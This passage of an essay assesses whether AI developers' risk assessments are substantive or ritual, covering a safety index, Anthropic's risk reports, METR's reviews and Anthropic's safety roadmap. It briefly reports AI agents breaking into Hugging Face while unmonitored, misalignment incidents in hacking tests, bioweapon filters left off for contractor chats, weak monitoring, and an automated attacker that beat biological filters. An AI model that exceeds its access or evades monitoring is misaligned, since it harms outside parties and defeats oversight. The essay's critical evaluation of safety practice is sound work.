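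The index isn't neutral either. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. These two indicators directly affect only the information-sharing grades, and the companies would probably rank in the same order without them.

A more serious problem is that good grades may be weak evidence that a company can anticipate risks. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. Five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents, which the company had not been monitoring, broke into Hugging Face. One failure doesn't prove the ranking wrong, since lower-ranked companies might have missed worse problems. But the reviewers mostly counted practices, and a company can add practices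 without getting better at prediction. Any published grade also gives companies a reason to produce whatever the graders look for. The institute could make its grades harder to game by also scoring how many of a developer's past forecasts came true.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, covered four dangers. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of such weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded that the benefits of continuing to develop AI outweighed the downsides.

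METR reviewed the section on automated research, which considers whether a model could speed up science or engineering enough to cause a catastrophe. In May it found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If nobody in a hypothetical survey of 20 people said "yes", as many as 14% of all staff might still say "yes" (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). METR's more basic objection was that AI could speed up research dangerously well before it automated all of it, a possibility Anthropic's argument left out.

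METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. But METR added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

The August report revealed a larger failure. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains, Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped suspicious messages from being logged, so nobody was reviewing them. Anthropic admits that a dangerous person could probably have got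 a job with one of the firms that supplied the contractors.

Anthropic then had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and most of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring, but such a search misses any danger the model can't detect.

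The February report did not cover the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic therefore retroactively raised its estimate of February's biological and chemical risk to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Anthropic had analyzed how well its filters worked, but apparently nobody had asked where they weren't running, which is the sort of error a list of threats tends to produce.

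Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after the summer's incidents with models in hacking tests. It wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". In other words, the company didn't fully trust its analysis and adjusted the rating by judgment. That was sensible, and more honest than defending the old rating, but it means the eight pathways and the long argument about them didn't determine the conclusion.

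In its October review of this part, METR again accepted the conclusion, mainly because of the models' limited abilities, but not the argument. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. This is the most serious evidence of ritual in the reports. If an assessment would come out as "low" whether the risk was low or moderate, people learn little from it, however careful its authors were.

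Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The test used to be whether a model could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and is now whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August report that its models may give such attackers significant help but don't meet the new standard. The change may be justified, since "significantly help" is vague. But when a company redefines a threshold as its models reach it, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or is avoiding the consequences. The company could remove that doubt by reporting its results under both definitions for a year.

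### Does disclosure show that the reports are serious?

The reports don't fit the theory of ritual in one important way. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to avoid inspection, but Anthropic invited it, though there were easier ways to look responsible. It gave METR access to non-public material, let METR publish two unfavorable reviews, and reported an eleven-month failure that had apparently harmed nobody. It also had a Claude model look for omissions in the August report and published the criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the evidence justified.

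This openness has limits. The Claude model spent 24 minutes on its review, and Anthropic said that two of the criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. It published the report anyway, which suggests that the schedule mattered more than the content on this point. According to the same review, Anthropic could have described in general terms an important incident that it had removed from the public version. When the report came out, the trust that helps govern Anthropic had not used its new power to demand an outside review.

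The disclosures are better evidence of honesty than of foresight. Anthropic reported the gap in its filters after someone had found it, and a company can be open about past mistakes without predicting the next one. The disclosures do make foresight easier to judge, because readers could compare the public February report with what came out in August and see that it had missed something important. Readers can't make that comparison with OpenAI's monthly reports, if they exist.

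### How a ritual can gain substance

A practice adopted as a ritual can later come into real use. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a new budgeting system largely for show, while its leaders went on making decisions in the old way. But the agency had to hire people who understood the system, and many of them believed in it. As they grew in number and influence, the agency began to actually use the system. An AI developer that hires forecasters to impress regulators could likewise end up with staff who insist on making forecasts properly.

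Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public list of goals that came with its new policy, shows how publicity might help. Most of the goals have dates, and Anthropic hopes the list will act as a "forcing function" on its departments. Missing a published deadline is embarrassing, so the concern for appearances that leads companies to adopt empty structures in Meyer and Rowan's theory could instead help get the work done.

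| Goal | Result by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build better internal red teaming by January 2027 | Met early |
| Finish the first phase of ambitious security projects by May 15 | Postponed to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Study how long to keep users' data | Report finished; no follow-up goal |
| Publish a plan for policymakers | Met in July |
| Ensure that Claude follows its constitution | Partly met, then retired |
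| Monitor all important internal AI work by January 2027 | Still open |

The red-teaming goal produced the most convincing result. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with the outside experts it had paid to attack its biological filters. The attacker matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, and it took a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. The company can now find some weaknesses sooner. By contrast, a company can meet a goal to write a report or start a project without foreseeing any risks.

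Anthropic was also willing to drop a check that was finding nothing new. It had been inspecting samples of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. The inspections found nothing that other reviews hadn't already caught, so Anthropic stopped doing them routinely rather than continue them as a ritual. But clean results alone can't show whether the data were fine or the inspection missed conflicts. Anthropic could find out by hiding 20 faulty examples in a sample and counting how many the inspection catches.

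In the roadmap, Anthropic also says it thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Yet its target date for strengthening security across the company, including protection against theft of its models, is July 1, 2027. If its systems do reach that level in early 2027, these defenses will be several months late.
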